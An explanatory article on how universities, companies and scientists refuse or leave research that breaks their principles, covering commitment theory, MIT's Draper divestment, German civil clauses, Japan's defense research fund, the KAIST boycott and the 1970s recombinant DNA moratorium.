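# How research labs refuse or leave work that breaks their safety principles

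## What withdrawal is and why pledges to withdraw are hard to keep

Withdrawal is an institution's decision to refuse, not renew, suspend or end work because it conflicts with the institution's stated principles. Universities, companies and groups of scientists have often published principles that limit the research they will do. Some rule out weapons or surveillance, and others name a level of danger at which the researchers promise to stop. American universities had to decide whether to withdraw from military laboratories during the Vietnam War, and biologists faced the same decision over gene splicing in the 1970s. AI companies have faced it since 2018, over military contracts and the training of more powerful models.

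Withdrawal is defined partly by its motive. A company that drops a contract because the work loses money has made an ordinary business decision, even if it publicly cites ethics. In practice, motives are mixed. When Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract, in October 2018, it said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

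### The forms it takes

Refusing to bid, as Google did with JEDI, usually costs an institution the least, because it gives up only income it hoped for. Non-renewal means finishing a contract and declining the next one. Google did this in 2018 with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Termination ends work or service before the contract expires, which puts current income at risk. Microsoft did this in September 2025, when it cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services.

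Scientists can also withdraw from work that isn't under contract. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg shelved his own plan to put DNA from a tumor virus into gut bacteria, a decision he could make without anyone's agreement. Three years later, he and colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments of that kind until a conference could assess the risks. This was a moratorium, an agreed halt that lasts for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met.

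An institution can also withdraw from work without stopping it. In 1973 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spun off the Draper Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems and continued to do so after the split. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the aim was to end the university's involvement or to have fewer missiles.

### Resignation is a different act

An employee who resigns on principle withdraws one person's labor. The institution may carry on as before, and usually does.

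The best-known case is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team to work on the atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he explained that he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds once the German bomb was no longer a threat.

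Rotblat's departure could influence almost no one at the time. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier portraying him as a Soviet spy. Rotblat could refute it because the agents had put dates on conversations they had invented. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The cover story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. The project lost one physicist, but his colleagues heard no argument for stopping, and the work continued to the test at Alamogordo.

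Resignations in 2026 were far more public, but they also did not change the institution's decision. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), two researchers' departures drew attention to Google's agreement to supply AI for classified military networks. Google remained one of the eight companies that the US Department of War had named as having such agreements.

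### Why a sincere promise can fail

A lab can sincerely pledge to withdraw and still break its pledge. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyzes the problem for governments, using a flood plain as one example. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once houses are built, its best course is to pay for dams and levees. Announcing beforehand that there will be no levees achieves little, because builders can foresee what the government will do. Unless a law forbids building there, they build, and the army engineers follow with the levees.

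Their other example, patents, is closer to a lab's situation. Before an invention exists, the prospect of a patent draws money into research. Once it exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, since the money has already been invested. A pledge not to build weapons also brings much of its benefit early, by attracting staff who would not otherwise come and reassuring customers and regulators. By the time a large contract tests the pledge, the lab already has many of those benefits, and keeping the pledge seems to bring only losses.

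The two-period version of their model shows exactly what goes missing. Let S be the social objective, π₂ the policy in period 2, and x₁ and x₂ people's decisions in periods 1 and 2. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people arrive at those decisions. A policymaker who decides afresh in period 2 takes x₁ as given and picks the π₂ at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance has an additional term on the left-hand side:

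(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor in front measures how much people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect later. The expression in brackets measures how much those decisions affect the objective, both directly and through what people do later. By period 2, people have already made their early decisions, so a policymaker who considers only what is best from then on ignores the whole term.

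Kydland and Prescott say that shortsightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker considers the entire future and never changes goals. This makes the problem harder to fix than executive greed, because putting more thoughtful people in charge would not remove it. Real labs also face problems that the model leaves out, such as new managers who never made the promise or a contract many times larger than the pledge's drafters imagined.

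### Tying hands and paying in advance

The remedy is a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Schelling (1956) showed how to make one in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to take his word for it, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he can convince the seller by showing him the bet.

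Schelling also described how such devices fail. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the strength of a commitment depends heavily on who can release the promiser. A company whose board can vote to amend its principles can release itself. Visible loopholes also weaken a commitment, as does vague wording. If a country promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can tell whether it has complied, and "responsible use" is no easier to check. Often a promiser can stake only its reputation. That requires an audience that can see both the promise and what happened afterwards, and a classified contract hides what happened afterwards.

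Schelling described the right to be sued as a legal privilege of corporations because it helps them make promises that others can rely on. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract. A list of ethical principles on a company's website typically doesn't let anyone sue the company for breaking them.

A later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), distinguishes two ways governments signal resolve. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters will remember. They sink costs when they pay up front, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not always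 operate in the real world, and that the reason remains a puzzle.

A lab can tie its hands by using publicity, contract terms or law to ensure that breaking its pledge would hurt it. Paying in advance could mean turning down smaller military contracts for years before a big one arrives. This gives outsiders evidence of how much the lab cares, but the big contract is just as tempting when it comes, because the lost money is gone whatever the lab decides. Spinning off a laboratory goes further than either, because the institution no longer has the means to do the work it pledged not to do.

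### A condition for keeping the pledge

A simple model puts these considerations together. It has four quantities, all but one of them in money:

- L is the income the lab loses by withdrawing.
- D is the harm the project would do, expressed in money terms.
- p is the probability that someone else does the work anyway.
- R is the cost to the lab of being seen to break its pledge.

If the lab withdraws, it loses L, and the harm still happens with probability p, so the expected cost is L + pD. If it takes the work, the harm happens and the lab pays for its broken word, at a cost of D + R. Withdrawing is the better course when the first sum is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

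R + (1 − p)D > L.

Withdrawal is expected to prevent (1 − p)D of harm, an amount that shrinks as p rises. This is the replacement problem, in which another party does the same work after one institution withdraws, so the withdrawal prevents less harm or none.

If L is $200 million and D is $1,000 million, the lab breaks even at p = 0.8 when there is no reputational cost. At p = 0.5, withdrawing prevents an expected $500 million of harm and costs $200 million, so the lab withdraws even if R is zero. At p = 0.9, withdrawing prevents an expected $100 million of harm, so the lab keeps its pledge only if R exceeds $100 million.

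The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the lab counts harm to strangers in full, as if the lab itself suffered it. Few organizations behave like that. If the lab counts only a tenth of the harm, 0.1 × (1 − p)D replaces (1 − p)D.

| Chance that someone else does the work | R needed if the lab counts all the harm | R needed if it counts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | more than 150 |
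| 0.8 | anything above zero | more than 180 |
| 0.9 | more than 100 | more than 190 |
| 1 | more than 200 | more than 200 |

In the right-hand column, p hardly matters. Going from an even chance of replacement to certain replacement raises the threshold only from 150 to 200. Such a lab decides almost entirely by comparing the income it would lose by withdrawing with what it would lose by breaking its promise. If its executives say they took a contract because a rival would have taken it, that probably had little influence on their decision.

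Other assumptions are easier to relax. The model treats R as certain, but if outsiders have only a one-in-four chance of discovering the breach, an R of 200 should count as only 50. The model also treats p as fixed, although a well-publicized refusal might persuade other labs to refuse or alert a competitor to an opportunity. Finally, it treats p as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it, and that person often wants the contract.

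### "Someone worse will do it"

The most common argument against withdrawing is that someone less scrupulous will take over the work, and that the lab will lose its chance to influence how the customer uses the technology.

If a replacement would do k times as much harm, the condition becomes R + (1 − pk)D > L. With p = 0.9 and k = 1.2, the harm term is −80. Withdrawing then increases harm on average, and the lab would keep its pledge only if R exceeded 280.

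Bernard Williams gives a famous example along nearly these lines in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the job will certainly go to someone who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. In the model's terms, p is 1 and k is above 1. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, should tell George to take the job, and Williams thinks the utilitarian must find this answer obvious.

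Williams thinks it is wrong. The zealous chemist is responsible for what he does in the laboratory, and George does not become responsible for it just because he could have taken the job. George may also have built his life partly around opposing these weapons. Requiring him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best overall outcome turns him into a channel for those plans, and Williams calls this a literal attack on his integrity.

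Williams himself identified a limit to this argument. In a companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers a visitor, Jim, the chance to shoot one and save the rest. Williams suspects that the utilitarian is right here and Jim should shoot. He suggests that the cases may differ partly because the people at risk in Jim's are actual and present. So a lab that could prevent a specific, imminent harm by staying has a weaker claim to Williams's defense than George does. A corporation also probably lacks integrity in Williams's sense, because it doesn't have a life built around convictions, as its employees do, but only a policy document that it can revise.

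An institution is better placed than George to set an example by refusing. Williams dismisses the idea that George's refusal might set one, since George is too obscure for anyone to follow, and adds that precedents depend on publicity and on the standing of whoever sets them. A leading university or AI company has both, so its refusal could lower p for everyone. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case.

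The standard framework for thinking about influence comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or complain and press for change from within (voice). According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, a review of Hirschman and his successors, he thought economists and political scientists each saw only part of this. Political scientists, for example, studied protest and lobbying but forgot that a dissatisfied union member can also quit. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work. A credible threat to leave makes complaints harder to ignore, but if the people who care most leave first, the complaints stop.

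People who stay on a project to influence it have to use that influence in time. When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they had not left too, some said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right and would join the debate after the test. Others meant to wait until the war with Japan was over, by which time the United States had used the bomb twice. Rotblat's own silent exit did not stop the bomb either. He recalled these conversations four decades later, and he had a stake in the answer.

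Objecting early does not guarantee that a lab will change course. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes a campaign inside the company against its Pentagon deal. The campaign appealed to senior figures and proposed a framework that, he writes, was not evaluated. Turner resigned after Google signed the deal.

A government listens to a lab partly because the lab might leave, much as a lab listens to an employee who might quit. This is a problem for the argument that a lab should stay because it is easy to replace and can do more good inside. If the lab is easy to replace, its threat to leave is weak, so the government will tend to give its advice less weight. EconoTimes reported that the Department of War had eight suppliers, so it would still have seven if one left.

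## Universities that bar or give up military research

### MIT gives up one laboratory and keeps another

In 1969 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could not give up military research without losing most of its research. Two laboratories that worked mainly for the armed forces accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million it spent on research that fiscal year, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. One was the Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded and still ran. Its staff had designed the guidance for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile with several warheads. The other, Lincoln Laboratory in suburban Lexington, worked on radar and air defense.

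Physics graduate students came up with the idea of a research stoppage and took it to sympathetic professors, according to a course guide from MIT OpenCourseWare. By 21 January the president and provost were briefing senior colleagues on a plan to halt research on 4 March for a day of discussion about scientists' social responsibility. MIT's *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969) note "considerable confusion" about who was sponsoring it. The protest mainly targeted Sentinel, a planned missile defense system, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T*.

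Students and professors organized the day separately. The professors, who called themselves the Union of Concerned Scientists, persuaded the administration to endorse a campus-wide day of reflection. According to a book review on the history site Bunk, this weakened the strike because students could now attend an approved event instead of stopping work on their own terms. No military contract ended that day, but one participant, writing in Inside Higher Ed fifty years later, described the stoppage as a symbolic warning to the country of how much it stood to lose if its scientists stopped cooperating.

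Protest continued, and in April radical students marched on the Instrumentation Laboratory. They wanted the university to shun all research aimed at killing people. Time reported that moderates complained that secret work violated free inquiry and that the laboratories drew talent away from housing, pollution and transportation. A panel of professors, students and administrators under William Pounds, dean of the management school, recommended that the laboratories gradually take up domestic and social research, reduce their secret military work and reject some weapons projects outright.

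In October MIT's governing board, the Corporation, decided to refuse weapons contracts and emphasize civilian research, and Draper retired as director. In The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), he said he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems but saw no reason to tear down an existing one. He also predicted that civilian projects would bring in too little money and that some researchers would leave for better-paid work.

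Radicals distrusted the new policy for the opposite reason. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that a protest coalition had obtained a private memorandum from Draper's successor, Charles Miller, to MIT's president. The coalition said the memorandum proved the conversion was a fraud, which Miller strongly denied. Gradual conversion invites this kind of dispute because a laboratory can add civilian projects for years without ending any of its missile projects.

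In May 1970 MIT decided to divest the laboratory instead. The Boston Globe (1971) put the cost to MIT at $5 million a year in "overhead", the part of a contract that pays a university's general expenses. The campus received about $50 million a year in federal research support at the time, so the loss was substantial but bearable. It was far smaller than the laboratory's budget, most of which MIT had just passed on to engineers and suppliers.

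The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory became independent of MIT, as a nonprofit corporation, on 1 July 1973. Its engineers went on to design the guidance for the Trident missiles that succeeded Poseidon. When an institution gives up work, it is usually unclear whether anyone else will do it, but MIT itself supplied the replacement, with the staff and contracts already in place. Student radicals had opposed divestment because MIT would have no say over a laboratory it did not own. They had wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and change what it did.

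Divestment addressed the moderates' objections. MIT no longer ran a secret missile-design lab beside its campus, and its president no longer had to defend one. But it kept Lincoln Laboratory, which it still operates for the US military. In practice, then, MIT gave up designing weapons but continued other defense research, such as radar. This distinction reflects a real difference in how directly a university contributes to a weapon, though a strict pacifist would find it arbitrary. A university that needed the income could also afford to observe it, because other defense research was still allowed.

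### German civil clauses

Some German universities have a civil clause, or *Zivilklausel*, which commits them to refuse military research before any particular contract is offered. The University of Bremen adopted the best-known one in 1986. Its academic senate, an elected body of professors, staff and students, refused to take part in any research with military uses or aims. It also called on members of the university to turn down research topics and funding that could serve armaments.

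The words "could serve" make this a very broad promise, since research on lightweight metals, satellite navigation or image recognition could nearly always help a weapons maker. Other universities chose narrower language. The Technical University of Darmstadt commits its research to peaceful goals and says that it should serve civilian purposes, which focuses on the researchers' intent. Some institutions have only a sentence in a mission statement. Campaigners count more than 70 of Germany's roughly 400 universities and colleges as having some kind of clause.

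Academic senates usually adopt the clauses, sometimes after students have voted for one. Some state governments have also required universities to have civil clauses. North Rhine-Westphalia did so from 2014 until a later government dropped the requirement in 2019. Bremen has required them by law since 2015, along with a procedure for ensuring that researchers comply.

The weak point of civil clauses is enforcement. The researcher usually decides first whether a project raises a problem, and an ethics committee may then advise on doubtful cases. In November 2013 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the US Department of Defense had paid at least 22 German universities and research institutes more than $10 million since 2000. Some of the recipients had civil clauses. Whether those recipients broke their clauses depends on the wording. A clause that bars military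 purposes may allow openly published basic research funded by the Pentagon, whereas Bremen's appeal to refuse money that could serve armaments seems to rule it out.

A little earlier, Bremen had a dispute over plans for the satellite company OHB, which built radar reconnaissance satellites for the German armed forces, to help pay for a professorship in space technology. Opponents thought this conflicted with the clause, and the head of OHB called for the university to abandon it. In 2012 the academic senate reaffirmed the clause. The dispute shows why dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications, causes more trouble than weapons research. A space engineer who never works on weapons may still train the people who build spy satellites.

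Critics also object that a civil clause violates academic freedom. Germany's constitution protects the freedom of research, and they read this as protecting a professor against a majority of colleagues as well as against the state. The constitutional lawyer Erhard Denninger argued in 2009 that such clauses are permissible, because the constitution also commits the country to peace and universities may set their own direction. The objection is much stronger against a clause that forbids a professor to pursue a question at all than against a university's refusal to sign a contract, since no researcher has a right to a particular sponsor.

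Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened a different objection, that a democracy under threat needs weapons and it seems unfair for universities to enjoy its protection while refusing to contribute. The federal coalition that took office in 2025 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and cooperation between civilian and military researchers. Defenders of the clauses can reply that the armed forces have two universities of their own and that several institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied-research organization, specialize in defense. That is a good reply to the charge that the clauses leave the country undefended, but it also implies that they probably prevent little military research.

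### Bavaria forbids the promise

Bavaria's law of 23 July 2024 to promote the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, forbids universities to limit research to civilian uses and states that results may also serve military purposes. It states that universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr. It also required them to cooperate whenever the state science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, found this necessary for national security.

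The teachers' union GEW and others challenged the law through a *Popularklage*, a Bavarian procedure that lets anyone ask the state's constitutional court to review a law. The case had 200 plaintiffs, according to GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026). *Beschluss des Bayerischen Landtags* (2025) records the state parliament's vote to take part in the case.

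On 3 March 2026 the Bavarian Constitutional Court struck down the duty to cooperate. It held that only the federal parliament may make laws about defense, so Bavaria had exceeded its powers and thereby also violated the freedom of research (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026). The court left the general instruction to cooperate in place.

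The ban on civil clauses survived too, because the court found this part of the challenge inadmissible. It held that the ban gives individual researchers more freedom, since a university can no longer stop an inventor from using results for military purposes. It added that the military gains no right to seize anybody's results. The ruling was narrower than Stemmler (2026) suggested in *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, a report for the left-wing daily Junge Welt, which said that the court had allowed the government to prohibit the clauses.

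The plaintiffs also argued that the ban takes away a university's power to set its own research direction. The court declined to decide that question because only a holder of the right to academic self-government can bring such a claim, if anyone can, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. A Bavarian university could therefore still bring the claim, but it would be suing the state that provides much of its budget, which may explain why none had joined this case.

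The state can no longer force a Bavarian university to work with the Bundeswehr, so its leaders can decline a particular project when it comes up, but they may not bind the institution in advance. Schelling's house buyer gained from a bet that he could not easily escape, and Bavaria has in effect outlawed that kind of commitment for its universities.

### Japan's Science Council and the defense ministry's fund

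Japan had a national norm against military research long before much military funding was available. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared that they would never take part in research for the purpose of war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, after news that the US Army had been funding Japanese research. The Council could not order universities to comply, so the norm depended on universities and their staff choosing to follow it.

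In 2015 Japan's defense ministry opened a fund for basic research with possible defense uses. *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について* (阿曽沼, 2015), an official's account of the fund's origins, explains that the boundary between civilian and defense technology had blurred and the ministry wanted an efficient way to bring in dual-use work. The ministry says that outside experts choose the projects, its staff do not interfere in the research, and researchers may publish their results freely.

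In March 2017 the Council responded with a third statement. It upheld its two earlier statements and expressed strong concern about the fund, whose purpose it considered plainly military. It asked each university to set up a technical and ethical review of such research, but didn't call for a ban. In reply to the ministry's assurances, the Council said that a sponsor with a military goal can influence research through the topics it offers and the way it supervises projects, even if it never censors a paper.

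The table gives the number of applications each year. The figures up to 2025 are the defense ministry's (防衛省) own count, from *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025). The 2026 figures come from J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026). "Universities" includes technical colleges and research institutes that universities share.

| Year | Applications from universities | All applications | Universities' share |
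|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 109 | 53% |
| 2016 | 23 | 44 | 52% |
| 2017 | 22 | 104 | 21% |
| 2018 | 12 | 73 | 16% |
| 2019 | 9 | 101 | 9% |
| 2020 | 9 | 120 | 8% |
| 2021 | 12 | 91 | 13% |
| 2022 | 11 | 102 | 11% |
| 2023 | 23 | 119 | 19% |
| 2024 | 44 | 203 | 22% |
| 2025 | 123 | 340 | 36% |
| 2026 | 291 | 560 | 52% |

The 2017 statement explains at most part of the fall in university applications from 58 to 9, because the largest drop came a year before it. Companies and public institutes also applied much less in 2016, so the universities' share barely changed. The 2016 drop probably had more to do with the fund itself, which had made only nine awards in its first year.

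The better evidence comes from 2017, when the fund's budget rose from 600 million yen to 11 billion, according to 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), the official slides for applicants. Applications from companies rose from 10 to 55. Those from universities fell from 23 to 22, then kept falling for two more years while the budget stayed at about the same level. The most plausible explanation is that the Council's statement and the campus rules that followed it held back universities but not companies.

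Hokkaido University gave up money from the fund that one of its researchers had already won. The money, awarded in 2016, was for work on reducing the drag on ships with small bubbles, which would save fuel on both ferries and destroyers. In 2018 the university withdrew from the project before its term was over, citing the Council's statement. The withdrawal shows that the statement could influence a decision about work under way, although the Council had no power to enforce it.

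The norm then weakened quickly. University applications roughly doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, then more than doubled in both 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 the defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that universities' attitude toward defense had clearly changed. *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), an editorial in the Nagano newspaper 信濃毎日新聞, reported that universities won 30 of that year's 47 awards and that 11 of them had never won one before. About one in ten university applications succeeded, compared with about one in sixteen from other applicants.

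Money is part of the explanation, but financial need alone can't account for the timing. The government has reduced its grants to national universities since they became separate corporations in 2004, a policy the editorial compared to starving out a besieged castle. The fund offers up to 2 billion yen over five years for a large project, according to 名古屋大学's notice to researchers, *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)* (2026). But the grants had been shrinking for years while applications stayed near ten, and the fund's budget was at most a few percent larger in 2025 than in 2017.

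Changing views of security and dual-use research fit the timing better. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Japan announced a large military buildup that December. The Council has taken a more measured position on dual-use technology since 2022, according to comments that Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University made to the South China Morning Post and that Мулько (2026) relayed in *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) likewise cited both financial pressure and geopolitical instability. The ministry also widened the fund's appeal in 2026 by adding medical topics that researchers might find easy to defend, such as the treatment of wounds and post-traumatic stress.

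Shinshu University, in Nagano, had refused to let its researchers apply, because the military might use their results. It reversed that policy in November 2025 and won three awards in 2026, one of them for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The university says it reviewed the applications strictly. The Nagano editorial complained that the university had not made the procedure clear and that its leaders had never properly faced the staff and students who objected.

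Nagoya University's 1987 Peace Charter rejects research and teaching for the purpose of war. In 2026 the university won an award for next-generation communications. Opponents held a rally, which the Chinese state broadcaster covered in *日本民间团体集会 反对大学研究用于军事目的* (央广网, 2026). Junosuke Yasukawa, a professor emeritus at Nagoya, argued there that the charter had been weak from the start because its drafters never acknowledged the university's own part in Japan's wars. The university can answer that the charter permits communications research because its purpose is not war. That answer is consistent with the text, and a promise about purposes will nearly always leave room for it when the work is basic research. The university has now moved from asking whether to apply to managing applications, and it asks researchers who want to apply to notify its research-safety office about three weeks ahead.

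The Science Council, which issued the three statements, stopped being a state organ on 1 October 2026 and became a special corporation. Its new president, Kazuto Kato, professor emeritus at Osaka University, promised to protect its independence, according to *学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」* (2026) in しんぶん赤旗, the Communist Party's daily. The change followed years of conflict with the government, which in 2020 refused to appoint six of the scholars the Council nominated.

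Supporters of the new law point out that the prime minister no longer appoints the members. Critics reply that the prime minister appoints the auditors and the people who evaluate the Council's work, which could give the government subtler influence. The Nagano editorial linked the reform to the surge in applications, but the dates don't support a strong link, because applications had begun to climb in 2023 and the 2025 deadline passed before parliament adopted the law. The reform matters more for the future, because a Council that depends on the government's goodwill may hesitate to issue a fourth statement.

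Japan's defense ministry plans to commission weapons research directly from universities from the 2027 fiscal year, according to しんぶん赤旗's *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026). The newspaper opposes the plan, and the ministry has yet to secure the budget. If the plan goes ahead, universities will find it harder to say that they are doing basic research that the military happens to fund.

### The KAIST boycott

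In South Korea, the pressure came from abroad. On 20 February 2018, KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, opened a joint research center for defense and artificial intelligence with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. The center's announced projects included systems to support military commanders, navigation for large unmanned submarines, pilot training, and software for recognizing and tracking objects. A Korean newspaper reported that the partners were joining a global race to develop autonomous weapons.

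On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST in an open letter organized by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales in Australia. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until its president gave an assurance that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking "meaningful human control".

The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST did not intend to develop such weapons, and promised that it would do no research that violated human dignity. He said the center was meant to work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. The researchers called off the boycott within a week.

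The center stayed open and kept working with Hanwha on military uses of AI. Hanwha's relationship with KAIST grew in 2021, when the group committed 10 billion won, then about $9 million, to a joint space research center at the university. The boycott's signatories had never asked KAIST to end its defense work. Walsh accepted that AI could save lives in military settings, and with North Korea across the border, a demand that KAIST give up defense research altogether would almost certainly have failed.

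The demand succeeded quickly because it was narrow. By KAIST's own account, the promise didn't require it to give up anything it had planned to do, while a long boycott would have damaged the university, which depends on international collaboration. It's hard to say how much harm the promise prevented. If Shin described the plans accurately, it prevented none at the time, although it made a later change of plan more embarrassing.

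The signatories also had no way to check compliance, because the settlement included no inspections and no agreed definition of meaningful human control. Software that helps a human operator track a boat can, with modest changes, help a weapon choose a boat to target. To catch a breach, outsiders would have to learn what Hanwha did with the software after it left the university.

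## Biologists who halted their own experiments

While the researchers who boycotted KAIST wanted another institution to hold back, biologists have three times called for a halt to their own work: on gene splicing in 1974, on bird flu in 2012 and on mirror-image bacteria since 2024. Each time, those calling for the halt included some of the few people who could have done the work.

### Recombinant DNA and the Berg letter

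By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, could insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They used one to make the gut bacterium *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, several scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy's president asked Paul Berg for advice.

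Berg's committee replied with an open letter in Science on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. The second joined DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar carriers. E. coli lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a laboratory strain might pass on its new genes. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only for caution. It admitted that it had little data and was judging a potential danger, not a demonstrated one.

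Cohen, Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis all signed. The committee had cited Hogness and Davis's unpublished work with fruit fly DNA to show how far the technique had come. Rivals could hardly dismiss the request as an attempt to hold them back, because the leaders in the field were stopping too. The halt was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". This condition was vague, but the committee also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the halt a practical deadline.

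The committee could not punish anyone who continued the experiments. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine describes the halt as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Full compliance is still plausible, because academic biologists benefit from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing one of these would have revealed the breach.

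### Asilomar replaces the halt with containment

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) explained the principle behind the decision in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*: containment should match the estimated risk. They combined physical barriers with biological ones, namely bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

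| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from primates or other warm-blooded animals into bacteria |
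| High | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to additional antibiotics |

The conference allowed work with animal viruses, which Berg's committee had halted, to resume in moderate-risk laboratories. It continued the halt only for experiments that it thought no existing facility could contain. These were cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and growing more than 10 liters of bacteria engineered to make a harmful product.

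These were only recommendations until 23 June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for its own laboratories and everyone it funded. NIH (1976) described the guidelines as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. On average, no more than one in 100 million bacteria of an EK2 strain could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. NIH funded the vast majority of American work in the field, so it could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Its director also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment.

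NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience showed that the dangers were minimal. In hindsight the halt probably prevented little or no harm. The scientists who called for it could not have known that in 1974, and it delayed most of the deferred experiments by only months.

### Scientists regulating themselves

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the halt and to lift it. Most of the people who assessed the risk at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, while the public would share the consequences of an escape. The organizers also focused the agenda on laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

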